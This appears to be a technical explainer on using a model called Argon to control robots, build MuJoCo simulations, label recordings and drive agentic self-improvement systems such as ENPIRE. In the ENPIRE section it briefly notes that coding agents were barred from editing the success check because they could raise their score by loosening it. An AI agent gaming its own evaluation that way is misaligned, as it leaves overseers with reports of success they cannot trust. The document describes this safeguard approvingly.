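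Slow replies are a problem mainly when something on the table can move. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) attributes the delay to the models' slow thinking and limited internet speeds. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini took about seven seconds per request, and each attempt averaged 35 requests and just over five minutes. Requests took up 77% of that time. The simulation paused during each request, so a late reply could not cause a failure, but on a real table a rolling can would keep moving while the robot waited.

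For a task the robot will repeat, the model can write the control code in advance. *Robotics Harness Optimization* describes a system in which coding agents write and refine a collection of control programs, keeping a new version only if it beats the previous one in trials. The robot then runs the finished code without having a model write more, whereas the strongest competing system makes up to 66 model calls per attempt. Running finished code is somewhat less flexible than having Argon decide each move.

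Long histories can also cause problems. Li and colleagues varied the number of earlier pictures they gave Gemini with the current one. It succeeded in 15 of 18 cases with no earlier pictures, 14 with one and 11 with three. Those differences are small, but cutting the text history had a clearer effect. Gemini needed more than 70 calls on average with only the last one or two exchanges, compared with 33 with the last eight. Berman and colleagues also found that dropping the first turn made models stop following basic conventions and get stuck in loops.

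The harness should therefore keep the instructions and recent text, but on long runs it can probably drop old pictures. Dropping them loses some of the caching discount, so on short runs it is simpler to leave them in.

### How much of the result belongs to the harness

The mug harness helps Argon a lot by providing a grid, a green line and contact detection. Rao doesn't test another model in the same harness or Argon in a plainer one, so the video can't show how much the model and the harness each contribute.

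Li and colleagues studied this question by testing other models. Their harness, K1, lets a model get measurements instead of estimating them from a picture. The model can use K1 to outline an object by name, measure the distance to a point, track that point as the arm moves, and get suggested ways to grasp the object. Separate neural networks outline objects, track points and suggest grasps. K1 also needs a depth camera.

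The main test used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. It changes the positions of the objects or the task itself, so that a robot can't succeed by repeating memorised movements. On the same 60 cases, the results were:

| Model | Camera images only | With K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 of 60 (63.3%) | 56 of 60 (93.3%) |

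Gemini with K1 did slightly better than Astra with camera images alone, but a lead of five cases could easily be chance. The paper's first version, from September 2026, reported a wider gap of 77.8% against 61.1%, but from only 18 cases (14 successes against 11). The gains within each model are much stronger evidence that the harness matters, and they were largest on tasks where the model had to pick out an object by its position relative to others.

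However, K1 does more than add measurements. It also changes the movement commands and the memory, and it handles `done` differently. In the plain harness, `done` ends the attempt. In K1, the simulator checks whether the task is really complete, and if it isn't, the model can carry on. Li and colleagues separated this check from the measuring tools in another 30 LIBERO-PRO cases with Gemini:

| | No completion check | With completion check |
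|---|---|---|
| Without measuring tools | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| With measuring tools | 30.0% | 70.0% |

The tools alone tripled the success rate, but most of the full improvement appeared only when the simulator could also signal to the model that the task was unfinished. On a real table, a developer would have to build this check, for instance by having a second model inspect the final picture, and it would make mistakes that the simulator doesn't.

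On a real Piper arm, Gemini succeeded in eight of nine attempts with K1 and one of nine with a plain harness. The tasks were placing a can, placing a bowl and sorting two objects, with three attempts at each. Both harnesses used the same arm controls, but K1 again added memory as well as measurements. Nine attempts per harness is a small sample, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

K1's tracking helped Gemini more than the depth and geometry tools did. Removing tracking cut Gemini's successes from 21 to 12 out of 30, while removing those tools cut them to 17. Tracking updates earlier measurements after the arm moves, which a new image alone doesn't do.

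Berman and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated arm. Coloured depth maps and outlines around objects made little difference. But Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a small cursor over the gripper's camera view and query what was there and how far away it was. This suggests that models benefit more from a specific number they can query than from another picture to interpret. The mug harness offers something similar through `deproject` and the numbered grid, although neither measures actual depth.

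Even with better measurements, Gemini failed most attempts at some tasks. With K1, it passed an object from one simulated arm to another in only 1 of 20 attempts. On a set of kitchen tasks that also involved driving the robot's base, it succeeded in 53 of 240.

Argon is a stronger model than Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it may rely less on its harness. Astra reached 63% from camera images alone, but it gained 30 points from K1, so Argon would probably be less successful without its grid and contact detection. A developer can check this by running the same task with the grid on and off, then trying a cheaper model with the grid on. If the cheaper model does just as well, the developer has little reason to pay for Argon on that task.

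## Having the model build a simulation and practise in it

For tasks where a failure could cause damage, Argon can build a simulation of the scene and practise in it before the real robot moves. Spot, for example, weighs about 40 kg with its arm, and if it fell over while pressing a bin pedal, it could break the arm or the bin. Robot developers have long used simulators, as Antipov notes. Here, a general model does the preparation, including modelling objects and setting physical parameters, which engineers have mostly done by hand.

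### How the sequence works

MuJoCo, the simulator in the Spot demonstration, is free software maintained by Google DeepMind. It reads a text file that describes each object's shape, mass and friction, and the joints between moving parts. From this it calculates forces and movement, in steps of 2 milliseconds by default. Argon writes the file, so it doesn't have to predict the physics itself. It needs an environment where it can run programs, such as Antigravity, to start the simulator, read the results and edit the file or the planned movement.

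The full sequence has six steps:

1. Argon looks at pictures or video of the scene and estimates where things are and how big they are.
2. It writes a digital twin of the objects and adds a model of the robot. Google DeepMind publishes free MuJoCo models of many robots, including Spot.
3. It adjusts the twin's physical parameters until the simulation matches measurements of the real system. Engineers call this system identification.
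4. It tries the task in the simulation, scores the result, changes the movement and tries again.
5. The real robot carries out the movement that worked best.
6. Argon compares the real result with the intended one and corrects the movement, or the twin, before the next attempt.

A developer can skip the third step and still get a simulation that runs and looks right, because MuJoCo fills in whatever the file leaves out. Its default density is that of water, so a soda can modelled as a solid cylinder weighs about 400 g, while a real empty can weighs about 13 g. That difference matters little to a 40 kg robot, but the same default can cause problems with the bin. A medium-sized bin modelled with 1 cm walls weighs around 8 kg, perhaps twice as much as a real one. The real bin may therefore slide away when a foot presses the pedal, even though the simulated one stays put.

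Practice changes numbers in the robot's program, such as how far the body leans or when the hand opens, but not Argon's weights. There may be only a handful of these numbers, so a few hundred simulated attempts can be enough. Training a neural network from scratch takes far more. Google Cloud describes running billions of simulations to train a humanoid's policy by trial and error, and using MuJoCo to check the result.

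Some parameters will stay uncertain even after fitting, so it is safer to practise over a range of values, a technique called domain randomisation, than with one best guess. If a pedal might need anything from 20 to 40 newtons (about the weight of 2 to 4 kg), a movement that opens the lid at both ends of that range is better than one tuned to exactly 30. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from World Labs, which develops simulation technology, describes varying a task's clutter, physics, camera viewpoint and starting state in the same way.

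### What the three inputs leave out

Rao says Argon can build a twin from the robot's cameras, first-person video of a person, or a sketch on paper. All three show shape much better than they show physics.

| Input | What it shows well | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cameras | Visible shapes and their positions relative to the robot | Mass, friction, hidden sides, the stiffness of springs and hinges |
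| First-person video | How parts move and in what order a person uses them | True size, the force of the person's hands, anything the hands cover |
| Paper sketch | Which parts there are and how they connect | Dimensions (unless written on it), depth, materials and all physical parameters |

The robot's own cameras are the best choice for a scene the robot is about to work in, because the harness knows where each camera is. In video from a head-mounted camera, a small bin nearby can look the same as a large bin further away, so Argon needs something of known size to tell them apart, such as a soda can, which is about 12 cm tall.

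A falling object can also be used to work out the scale. In *t* seconds it drops ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², so it drops 44 cm in 0.3 seconds. If it falls 220 pixels in that time, each pixel covers 2 mm at that distance from the camera. The fall doesn't reveal the object's mass, since heavy and light objects fall at nearly the same rate.

Sketches suit scenes that don't exist yet, or mechanisms a camera can't see. For example, an arrow from a pedal to a lid can show that the pedal opens the lid, which isn't visible in a photo of a closed bin. Rao describes the resulting twins as "physically calibrated", but a sketch contains no measurements to calibrate against. Physical values such as weight have to come from the developer, Argon's estimate of what bins typically weigh, or later tests on the real object.

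World Labs adds two problems that affect any input. Cameras and robots can differ from their specifications, and cables, packaging and some tools bend in ways that simple models don't capture. A crumpled napkin does too, so the mug-and-napkin task would be harder to simulate than it looks.

### Fitting the parameters

To fit a twin, the developer has the real robot and the simulated one perform the same action, then changes the parameters to reduce the difference. Suppose the robot records an object's position *y* at several moments, and the simulator predicts the position *ŷ* at the same moments from a set of parameters θ. The program looks for the θ that gives the smallest total error:

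*E*(θ) = Σ (*y* − *ŷ*(θ))²

Argon can write this search as an ordinary script. The harder part is choosing actions that reveal the missing values.

Friction is fairly easy. Suppose the gripper pushes a mug, which leaves the fingers at 0.5 m/s and slides 4 cm before it stops. The friction coefficient *μ* follows from the speed *v* and the distance *d*:

*μ* = *v*² / (2*gd*) = 0.25 / (2 × 9.81 × 0.04) ≈ 0.32

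The mass cancels out of this formula, so the slide can't be used to find it. Pushing the mug slowly takes a force of *μmg*, where *m* is the mass, so measuring that force gives only the product of the friction coefficient and the mass. A reading of 1 newton fits a 340 g mug with a coefficient of 0.3 as well as a 200 g mug with one of 0.5. Lifting the mug gives the mass, from the extra load on the arm's motors, and a push then gives the friction coefficient.

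Because wrong values can cancel each other out like this, a simulation can match the fitting data perfectly and still fail on the next task, so it is worth testing on an action that wasn't used in the fitting. World Labs runs the same sequence of actions on the real robot and in the simulation, in open loop, so neither can correct itself. This makes the test demanding, because a small early error has time to grow. In its example, a two-armed robot packs a box, and the objects' movements in the simulation closely match the real ones.

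### Spot and the bin pedal

Spot had already picked up soda cans in Boston Dynamics' earlier demonstration with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It now also has to open the bin with one foot while its arm holds the can.

In a three-sentence prompt, Rao tells Argon roughly where two cans are, names the skill to use, and asks for checks on the foot and the hand. Rao doesn't mention MuJoCo or practice, so either the skill includes the rehearsal or Argon added it on its own. A developer who wants a rehearsal should ask for it explicitly.

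In the video, Spot picks up a can and checks it with the wrist camera, and Argon then practises the three-legged stance in MuJoCo. The simulated bin is articulated, meaning it has moving parts. A simple version needs a hinge for the pedal, a hinge for the lid and a rule that links them, such as the lid opening 80 degrees as the pedal goes down 15. It doesn't need the rod that connects them inside a real bin.

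Balance is the main thing to practise. A robot standing still stays up if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. When Spot lifts its front-right foot, that area becomes a triangle. One edge of the triangle, from the front-left foot to the rear-right foot, runs under the middle of the body, so if Spot's weight is exactly centred, it is about to tip. Spot has to lean back and to the left before it lifts the foot.

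Suppose the feet form a rectangle 60 cm long and 34 cm wide. Shifting the body 5 cm back and 5 cm to the left puts the centre of mass nearly 7 cm inside the triangle. If Spot then reaches forward with its arm, moving the overall centre of mass 6 cm forward, it loses about 3 cm of that margin. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from the demonstration. Because reaching with the arm can reduce the balance margin, it makes sense to rehearse the arm and legs together.

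Until the pedal reaches the bottom, it pushes back only as hard as its spring, so Spot can't lean on it as it would on the floor. If the real spring is stiffer than the simulated one, the foot may stop halfway and leave the lid partly closed. If it is softer, the foot drops sooner than planned and the body lurches forward. A camera can't show the stiffness, so Argon has to either practise over a range of values or have Spot press the pedal gently first.

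Rehearsal also can't guarantee that Spot's foot is above the real pedal, because Spot may have stopped a few centimetres from where the simulation assumed. The checks are meant to catch this. Before Spot steps down, Argon has to confirm in the front cameras that the target for the front-right foot is centred on the pedal. Before Spot lets go of the can, two agents, a "foot-verifier" and a "hand-verifier", have to confirm both the step and the position of the hand in the bin.

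Checking the foot again at that point is sensible, because the lid can close on the arm if the foot slips. The prompt also specifies a three-dimensional check of the hand, because in a single picture a hand in front of the bin can look as if it is inside.

The two agents check different things, so neither is a backup for the other. If the agent checking the hand wrongly approves one bad position in ten, a misplaced hand gets through one time in ten, however reliable the foot check is. If both agents run on Argon, they may also share the weaknesses of the model that planned the movement. A better backup would be a different kind of measurement, such as the force on the foot or a depth reading inside the bin.

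Rao's prompt doesn't define "centred" or specify what Spot does after a failed check, so a developer adapting it should also add both. "Centred" could mean within 2 cm, for example, and a reasonable default for the pedal would be for Spot to lift its foot, step back and look again.

### Apollo and the cornhole board

In the cornhole demonstration, Argon starts from a video of a person playing the game and has to produce a throw in simulation. 何 reports that the simulated scene contained the body of the Apollo 2 humanoid as well as the board. Argon used it to adjust the robot's posture and swing until the arm could move through a smooth arc. Copying the person's joint angles wouldn't have been enough because, as Antipov points out, the movement has to suit the robot's own joints and what its motors can do.

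Argon measured the board's position with the robot's cameras, but 何 doesn't describe full system identification, in which Argon would also estimate the bag's friction or the arm's delay from real throws. The corrections after real throws changed the release point, and 何 doesn't mention any change to the simulation.

A simplified throw shows why some correction was almost inevitable. If a bag leaves the hand at speed *v* and angle *θ* and lands at the same height, and air resistance is ignored, its range *R* is:

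*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

At 6 m/s and 45 degrees, the range is 36 / 9.81, or about 3.7 m. Because the range depends on the square of the speed, a 1% error in speed changes it by about 2%, or 7 cm. A regulation cornhole hole is about 15 cm wide, so a bag aimed at the centre would land close to the rim. Neither 何 nor Antipov gives the distance in Google's demonstration, so the real tolerance may have been larger or smaller. Real bags can also land short and slide up the board into the hole, so the game tolerates more error than this calculation implies.

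Other errors have quite different effects:

| Error in the example throw | Effect on where the bag lands |
|---|---|
| Speed 1% too high or low | About 7 cm long or short |
| Launch angle off by 1 degree | About 0.2 cm short |
| Direction off by 1 degree | About 6 cm to the side |

The launch angle hardly matters here because range peaks at 45 degrees and changes very slowly around that peak. The simulation has to be accurate about speed and direction.

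Air resistance alone could cause a miss. MuJoCo omits it by default, and it could shorten this throw by roughly 10 to 30 cm, depending on how a standard 450 g bag turns in flight. Release timing is another likely source of error. A hand moving at 6 m/s travels 6 cm in 10 milliseconds, so if the real fingers open that much later than the simulated ones, the bag starts from a different place and leaves at a different angle. A correction of a few centimetres to the release point, like the one 何 describes, is equivalent to a timing change of only several milliseconds.

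A simple rule is enough to correct an error that repeats. If the first bag lands at 3.45 m instead of 3.67 m, the speed should go up by the square root of the ratio:

6 × √(3.67 / 3.45) ≈ 6.19 m/s

A big advantage of correcting on the real robot is that Argon can adjust for a shortfall without identifying whether air resistance, a weak motor or a sticky grip caused it, as long as the cause is the same on the next throw.

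If the bags land in slightly different places at random, though, correcting the full error after every throw increases the spread, because it treats each random miss as a fault in the aim. A typical scatter of 3 cm grows to about 4.2 cm. Averaging the errors of several throws, or correcting only part of each error, works better.

#### Does it count as zero-shot?

Argon probably learned the throw without any change to its weights, since neither 何 nor Antipov mentions further training. But it had a demonstration of the task, so the result doesn't meet the definition of zero-shot control unless "demonstration" covers only recordings of robots.

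The seven successes in a row also came after Argon had tuned the throw on this robot, and they are limited evidence of reliability because the number of earlier attempts is unpublished. "Learned from one video and corrected on the robot" would be a more accurate description.

The result is still impressive, especially if it took hours, as 何 reports, instead of the weeks needed to build a simulation by hand. But Antipov notes that Google has published no data comparing the cost or speed with conventional methods. Google also hasn't shown how well the throw works when conditions change. The release point was tuned for one distance and one kind of bag. If someone moves the board, Argon can measure it again and recalculate the throw, but part of the old correction may no longer apply.

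### Practising in generated video

Unlike a physics simulator, which needs a number for every property that affects the task, a video world model needs none. In the Scrabble demonstration, Argon inspects frames from each video that Gemini Omni generates, then writes the next instruction.

Arranging the five tiles took 33 steps, or six to seven per tile. Rao's prompt contains several rules that suggest what tends to go wrong:

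- Argon should ask for one simple movement in a single direction at a time. Long instructions probably give Omni more chances to drift from the plan.
- Hands that aren't in use should stay back, so that they don't block the view of the tiles. Argon has only the frames to judge from.
- After an object moves, Argon should state which part of the workspace is now empty. Without this, Omni might draw the tile in its new place and leave a copy in the old one.
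- Each action needs a timestamp. In the sample, the first two actions are 2.5 seconds apart.

The rule about empty areas shows the main difference between the two methods. A tile in MuJoCo has one position at any moment, which the program can read to a fraction of a millimetre. Generated video represents the tile as a pattern of pixels, and nothing forces it to remain a single solid object.

The video also contains no joint angles, forces or gripper commands. To use it on a real robot, a developer would have to track the hands and convert their movement into commands. Argon did something similar with the cornhole video, but that video showed a real person moving under real physics. A generated video may look convincing even when a hand moves a tile with too little friction to do so in reality.

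Generated video could be useful for choosing the order of steps, or for materials such as cloth that are hard to describe with parameters, but it is a poor way to tune a throw. A video model could show the bag going into the hole whether the intended speed was 5.9 or 6.1 m/s, so Argon could not use the video to choose between them.

### Are simulators worth the trouble?

The usual objection to physics simulators is that they are expensive to build and lose information about the real world. World Labs accepts much of this. It says that building a simulation for each task has traditionally been costly and hard to scale, and that simulations tend to differ from reality in appearance, shape and movement.

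A model like Argon mainly reduces the cost of building a simulation. Ten revisions of a 5,000-token scene file use 50,000 output tokens, which cost $1 at the price since 1 December of $20 per million ($0.50 at the launch price), plus the cost of input and reasoning. An engineer still has to check the result, which could easily take longer than Argon takes to write it.

Simulated throws take much less time than real ones. If a real throw takes 30 seconds, including fetching the bag, a thousand throws take more than eight hours. A simulator running at fifty times real speed finishes a thousand two-second throws in 40 seconds. For larger jobs, Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* describes MuJoCo-Warp, an open-source version of MuJoCo from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA that is up to 100 times faster than the standard one. Much of that speed comes from running many copies of a scene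 at once on a graphics processor, so it helps a developer tuning one throw less than one generating data to train another policy.

The objection about lost information is harder to answer, because a simulation contains only what its author put in. If nobody models the cable hanging from the arm, the robot can't learn to avoid it. But generated video also loses information, including the forces that determine whether Spot falls over. With a physics simulator, a developer can at least see the assumptions and change them, for example by opening the file, doubling the stiffness of the pedal's spring and running the test again.

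World Labs also reports that policies trained entirely in its simulations worked on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware. This is evidence that a simulation can be useful despite the lost information. However, World Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it acquired the simulation company SceniX a week before publishing the results. It also captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, so its results may not carry over to a twin that Argon builds from a few pictures.

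Whether a simulation is worth building depends mostly on how much harm a real failure would do. The mug-and-napkin task probably doesn't justify one, because the napkin is hard to simulate and a failed attempt does little harm. The choice is less clear for cornhole. The robot has to make real throws in any case, but practice in simulation can get the first one near the board and rule out swings that would strain the arm or hit the robot's own body. The case for simulation is strongest for Spot's three-legged stance, because the robot's legs, the pedal and the lid are rigid parts that MuJoCo handles well, and even a rough simulation can show that a planned reach would tip the robot over.

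## Labelling recordings and training a separate robot policy

Argon can also improve a robot without controlling it. A separate policy moves the robot, and Argon prepares the policy's training data or runs its training. The policy is usually a neural network but can be an ordinary program. Setting this up takes longer than sending commands to an arm, but the robot doesn't have to wait for a reply from Argon before each movement.

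### Labelling a recording after the event

A raw robot recording is a video with a table of numbers, such as joint angles, the gripper's opening and the commands sent. It doesn't describe what the robot did or show which parts were worth copying. Engineers have usually added those labels by watching the video. In hindsight labelling, a model adds them instead, and it can see how the attempt ended before scoring any part. If a mug slips out of the gripper halfway through, the model can mark the earlier grasp as poor.

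Rao calls Argon's labelling "multimodal", which presumably means that Argon uses sensor readings as well as video. Rao also calls it "agentic", presumably meaning that Argon works in several steps, for instance by skimming the whole recording and then requesting more frames around the moment of contact.

For the mug-and-napkin task, a developer would give Argon:

- the instruction the robot was following;
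- frames from the wrist camera and, if possible, a second camera;
- gripper and joint readings with matching times;
- a definition of success, such as "mug upright, napkin inside, gripper clear of both".

Argon would then divide the recording into segments. For each one, it would write the start and end times, what happened, whether it worked, the likely cause of any failure and a progress score. Rao also lists a detailed understanding of dexterity, so the descriptions can presumably cover how the fingers held an object as well as where it went.

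Labels can make failed attempts useful too. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the problem that robot time is expensive and early successes are rare. If only a completed task earns a reward, a failed attempt earns none, even when the robot did something relevant along the way. They keep the recorded movements but change the instruction to describe a task that the robot did achieve. If the robot drops the napkin beside the mug, the recording becomes a good example of "put the napkin beside the mug". This teaches the policy to pick up and carry a napkin, but not how to get it over the rim, which is where the robot failed.

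### From progress scores to a value function

The scores below are invented, for a 32-second recording in which the robot drops the mug once and then recovers.

| Time | What the recording shows | Value | Change | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The gripper is above the fallen mug | 0.20 | | |
| 8 s | The fingers hold the mug | 0.45 | +0.25 | 1.65 |
| 16 s | The mug has slipped out and rolled away | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
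| 24 s | The mug is upright | 0.60 | +0.45 | 2.46 |
| 32 s | The napkin is in the mug | 1.00 | +0.40 | 2.23 |

Because the attempt succeeded, a simple success label would mark all of it as worth copying, including the slip. The changes in value distinguish the useful parts from the slip.

A common way to train a policy from recordings is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. The training program compares the action the policy would take in each recorded situation, *π*(*s*), with the action *a* in the recording, and adjusts the policy to reduce the total error:

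*E* = Σ *w* (*π*(*s*) − *a*)²

If every weight *w* is 1, the policy learns the slip as thoroughly as the recovery. The table instead uses *w* = exp(Δ*V* / 0.5), where Δ*V* is the change in value over the stretch. Setting the mug upright then counts about 4.5 times as much as dropping it. A divisor smaller than 0.5 would make the difference larger. The stretches here are equally long, but if they weren't, the developer should divide each change by the stretch's duration. Otherwise, long stretches would get high weights just for being long.

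Instead of weighting the stretches, a developer can rank them and throw out the worst, or keep them all and tag each one "better" or "worse". With tags, the policy learns both kinds of behaviour, and the software always passes it the "better" tag when the robot runs.

In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the change in value can serve as the reward, which gives the policy partial credit long before its first full success. Decreases in value have to count as well as increases, because otherwise the robot could keep collecting rewards by repeatedly grasping and dropping the mug. When both count, the rewards in the table add up to 0.80, the difference between the first and last values, regardless of the values in between.

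These scores cover only one recording. A value function has to score moments that nobody has labelled, so the developer would normally train a small network to predict Argon's scores from the camera picture alone. The picture doesn't show what happens next, so if some grasps that look alike hold and others slip, the network learns roughly their average score. That is the right estimate while the outcome of the grasp is still unknown.

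#### How far to trust the scores

Progress is hard to judge from video. Hansen and Xu present live progress tracking as a main improvement in Gemini Robotics ER 2, but *Gemini Robotics ER 2 explained*, a newsletter article, puts the model's score on progress classification at 57.4%. If that is the test with five bands of progress, guessing would score about 20%, so the model is much better than chance but still wrong on more than two frames in five. Argon may do better, but its 87% on ERQA doesn't show whether it does, because ERQA doesn't test scoring a whole recording.

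A change between two scores is usually less accurate than a single score because it combines two errors. If each score is typically off by 0.1, and the errors are independent, a change is typically off by about 0.14. Every change in the table is larger than that, but a developer who scored the same recording every second would get smaller changes and be training mostly on noise.

The model may also give scores that rise steadily with time whatever the frames show, because progress does rise steadily in most recordings. A simple test is to give it the frames in shuffled order. If the scores follow the new order rather than the content of the frames, they are useless for weighting. It also helps to have a person score 20 or 30 recordings, including several failures, and compare those scores with the model's.

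Labelling itself is fairly cheap. At one frame per second and 1,120 tokens per frame, the 32-second recording takes about 36,000 input tokens. The standard price since 1 December is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so labelling the recording with 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, costs about 16 cents. A thousand such recordings cost about $163, or half that with batch processing.

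### The desk experiment

Google's best evidence that Argon can improve another policy comes from an experiment that started with one photo of a desk. According to Antipov, Argon turned the photo into a 3D simulation for robot arms, drew up a set of 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 simulated training episodes. Google then used this data to improve a real robot:

| Result on the real robot | Before | After |
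|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 56% | 75% |
| Mean time per task | 35 s | 24 s |

The failure rate fell from 44% to 25%. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the robot's average working time per success fell from just over a minute to about half a minute.

These results come from Google's internal tests, and Antipov notes that nobody outside the company had confirmed them. Antipov also doesn't say how many real attempts they are based on. Nine and 12 successes in 16 attempts each would round to the same percentages, and a gap of three successes could easily be luck. With one attempt at each of the 77 tasks, the figures would be 43 and 58 successes, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance.

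It's also unclear which policy Google trained and what data it had already learned from when it scored 56%. A policy that had never seen the desk would probably improve with almost any practice there. To show that Argon's data is good value, Google would have to compare it with, say, a day of recordings made by a person steering the arms. Antipov reports no such comparison of cost or speed.

#### How one photo can yield thousands of episodes

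The 4,500 episodes average about 58 per task. In each episode, something has to move the simulated arm successfully, and Antipov doesn't explain how Google did that. Argon could have written control code and kept the attempts that worked.

Another method starts with one human demonstration. In *SimScale* (2026), agents write programs that generate many physically plausible objects of the same category, such as mugs with different widths and handles. A second component adapts the demonstration to each shape. In more than 5,000 trials on real robots, policies trained only on this data outperformed the strongest competing method by about 30%. *SimScale* calls this "zero-shot" transfer, a fourth meaning of the term, because the policies had plenty of training on the task but none of it used real data.

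*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's Astra to build both digital twins and "digital cousins", scenes that resemble the real one without copying it. Cousins are particularly useful when starting from a single photo. For example, a policy trained on many plausible versions of a stapler is less likely to depend on one wrong guess about the stapler's weight or the side the photo doesn't show.

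### Self-improvement on the real robot

Rao also lists "iterative self-improvement on hardware". The cornhole corrections that 何 describes are a simple case, since Argon only had to change the release point of one movement. Improving a whole policy this way takes hundreds of attempts, and the robot needs a way to put the objects back and tell whether it succeeded.

NVIDIA and its university partners have built a system that does both. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents run experiments on up to eight stations, each with two arms, three or four cameras and its own computer. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6, all older than Argon.

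In the first of the work's two stages, the agents use feedback from people to write the code that resets the scene and checks the result. For the check, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent looks for a test that tells them apart. To decide whether a zip tie is fastened, one agent ended up testing whether the strap passes through the head in two camera views, because a single view gave false positives. It also got the check to run in under 150 milliseconds.

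Besides tidying up, resets can focus the robot's practice on the hardest part of a task. When the task is inserting a pin, for example, the reset code puts the pin just above the hole.

In the second stage, the agents improve the policy without human help. They read papers, change the training code, run the robot, look at the recordings and try again. They can use imitation, reinforcement learning or hand-written rules. They can't edit the reset code or the success check, because an agent could then raise its score by loosening the definition of success.

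On the pin task, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few accounted for most of the gain. The best, keeping the reinforcement learning policy close to the recorded demonstrations, added 10.8 percentage points. Later changes, such as a different batch size, added about one point each.

#### What the 99% figure means

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks that include pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. They count a trial as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99.

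The tries aren't independent, because the policy observes each failure and can adjust. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery matters for real use. Their argument is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but less relevant when the first failure breaks something or the robot has only a few seconds.

The results also varied a lot between agents. All three solved the block-pushing task in simulation, two of them reaching 95% in about two hours, but two of the three failed on a real robot with hand-written rules. Real friction and contact vary between attempts and between robots, so a rule that works once may not work again.

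More robots helped, though at a price:

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inserting pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

Eight robots working for two hours used 16 robot-hours, three times as many as one robot needed. Token use also rose faster than the number of robots. Agents in larger teams spent more time reading each other's work, which left the robots idle.

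For a developer with one robot arm, the more useful finding may be that lessons from one task can help with another. After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked. Adding this summary to the instructions for seating a graphics card in its socket helped new agents reach a high success rate, even though they had none of the earlier recordings or trained weights.

The code is public, so a developer could try Argon in it, but the choice of harness matters. In a simplified block-pushing test, Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest combination. Codex with Opus 4.7 was the least efficient, and the same model did better in Claude Code.

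#### What people still do

| Job | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Define success | Write the code that checks each attempt | Describe the task, record successes and failures, and set the accuracy and speed the check needs |
| Reset the scene | Write and run the reset movements | Give feedback until the resets work reliably |
| Improve the policy | Choose methods, change code and run trials | Set the target, such as 50 successes in a row |
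| Keep the station running | Retry after ordinary failures | Build, calibrate and maintain the hardware |

Xiao and colleagues treat the human work as something done once for each task. That makes sense for a factory that will insert the same pin for a year, but a household robot with 77 different tasks would need 77 success checks and 77 reset routines, unless some of the routines can share code. Xiao and colleagues also thank five people in the acknowledgements for operating the fleet, so "without human intervention" describes the research decisions more accurately than the operation of the robots.

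ENPIRE's second stage includes reading papers, and Argon may also be able to reproduce them. 中财网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Argon 物理推理模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists paper reproduction as one of Argon's four functions in robotics. But it gives no example, and Rao's overview of the four areas doesn't mention paper reproduction, so it is too early for developers to count on this ability.

### Learning from a failed attempt in simulation

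Agents developed by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, use a recording of a real failure to correct the simulation, instead of repeating the task on hardware until it works. IEEE Spectrum covered this work, by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues, under the name "agentic robotics".

It is meant for nearly repetitive jobs. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where the robot and its workspace stay the same but parcels arrive in different positions. Such jobs are common but expensive to automate, partly because engineers have to reassemble the software for seeing, grasping and recovering from errors for each one.

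The Berkeley agents write that software as a graph of separate skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp and closing the gripper without hitting anything. The finished policy is therefore a program an engineer can read. The agents run it in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator under varied conditions, find the steps that fail most often and rewrite them.

科技日报's *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (2026) describes one test in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave Astra a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a simulator. In less than an hour, it built and tuned a simulation that reproduced the video, including how the sponge deformed. The agents then wrote a control program, refined it in the simulation and ran it successfully on the real robot.

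In one run, the robot knocked the rod over because the system had misjudged its weight. The researchers gave the video of the failure back to the AI, which corrected the simulation and then the program. Using failures this way is probably the most useful idea here for someone working with Argon, because a failure can provide a measurement that the original pictures lacked. In this case, the way the rod toppled gave some information about its weight.

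The method has also been used commercially. 科技日报 reports that Ambi Robotics used it to analyse parcel-sorting data and update its robots, and that in tests each robot sorted more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, or about 41 a day. The update is on roughly 30% of the company's US fleet, which suggests that the company trusts it, but a gain of that size is little evidence of how the method would do on a new task.

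### Should robots learn mainly in simulation?

Robotics researcher Kyle Vedder claims in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will become reliable through reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators, with scenes built from real places. This claim is much broader than any of these experiments can support alone.

The argument draws on the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text. This left them prone to confident errors and to treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning then scored whole attempts by their results, so models that couldn't notice and correct an error did badly. Vedder thinks robot policies are now at the imitation stage, with a similar reliability problem and far less data, since robot recordings don't exist on the scale of internet text. People usually correct the robot when it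 goes wrong and add the corrections to the training data, but Vedder considers it untenable to do that for every new task.

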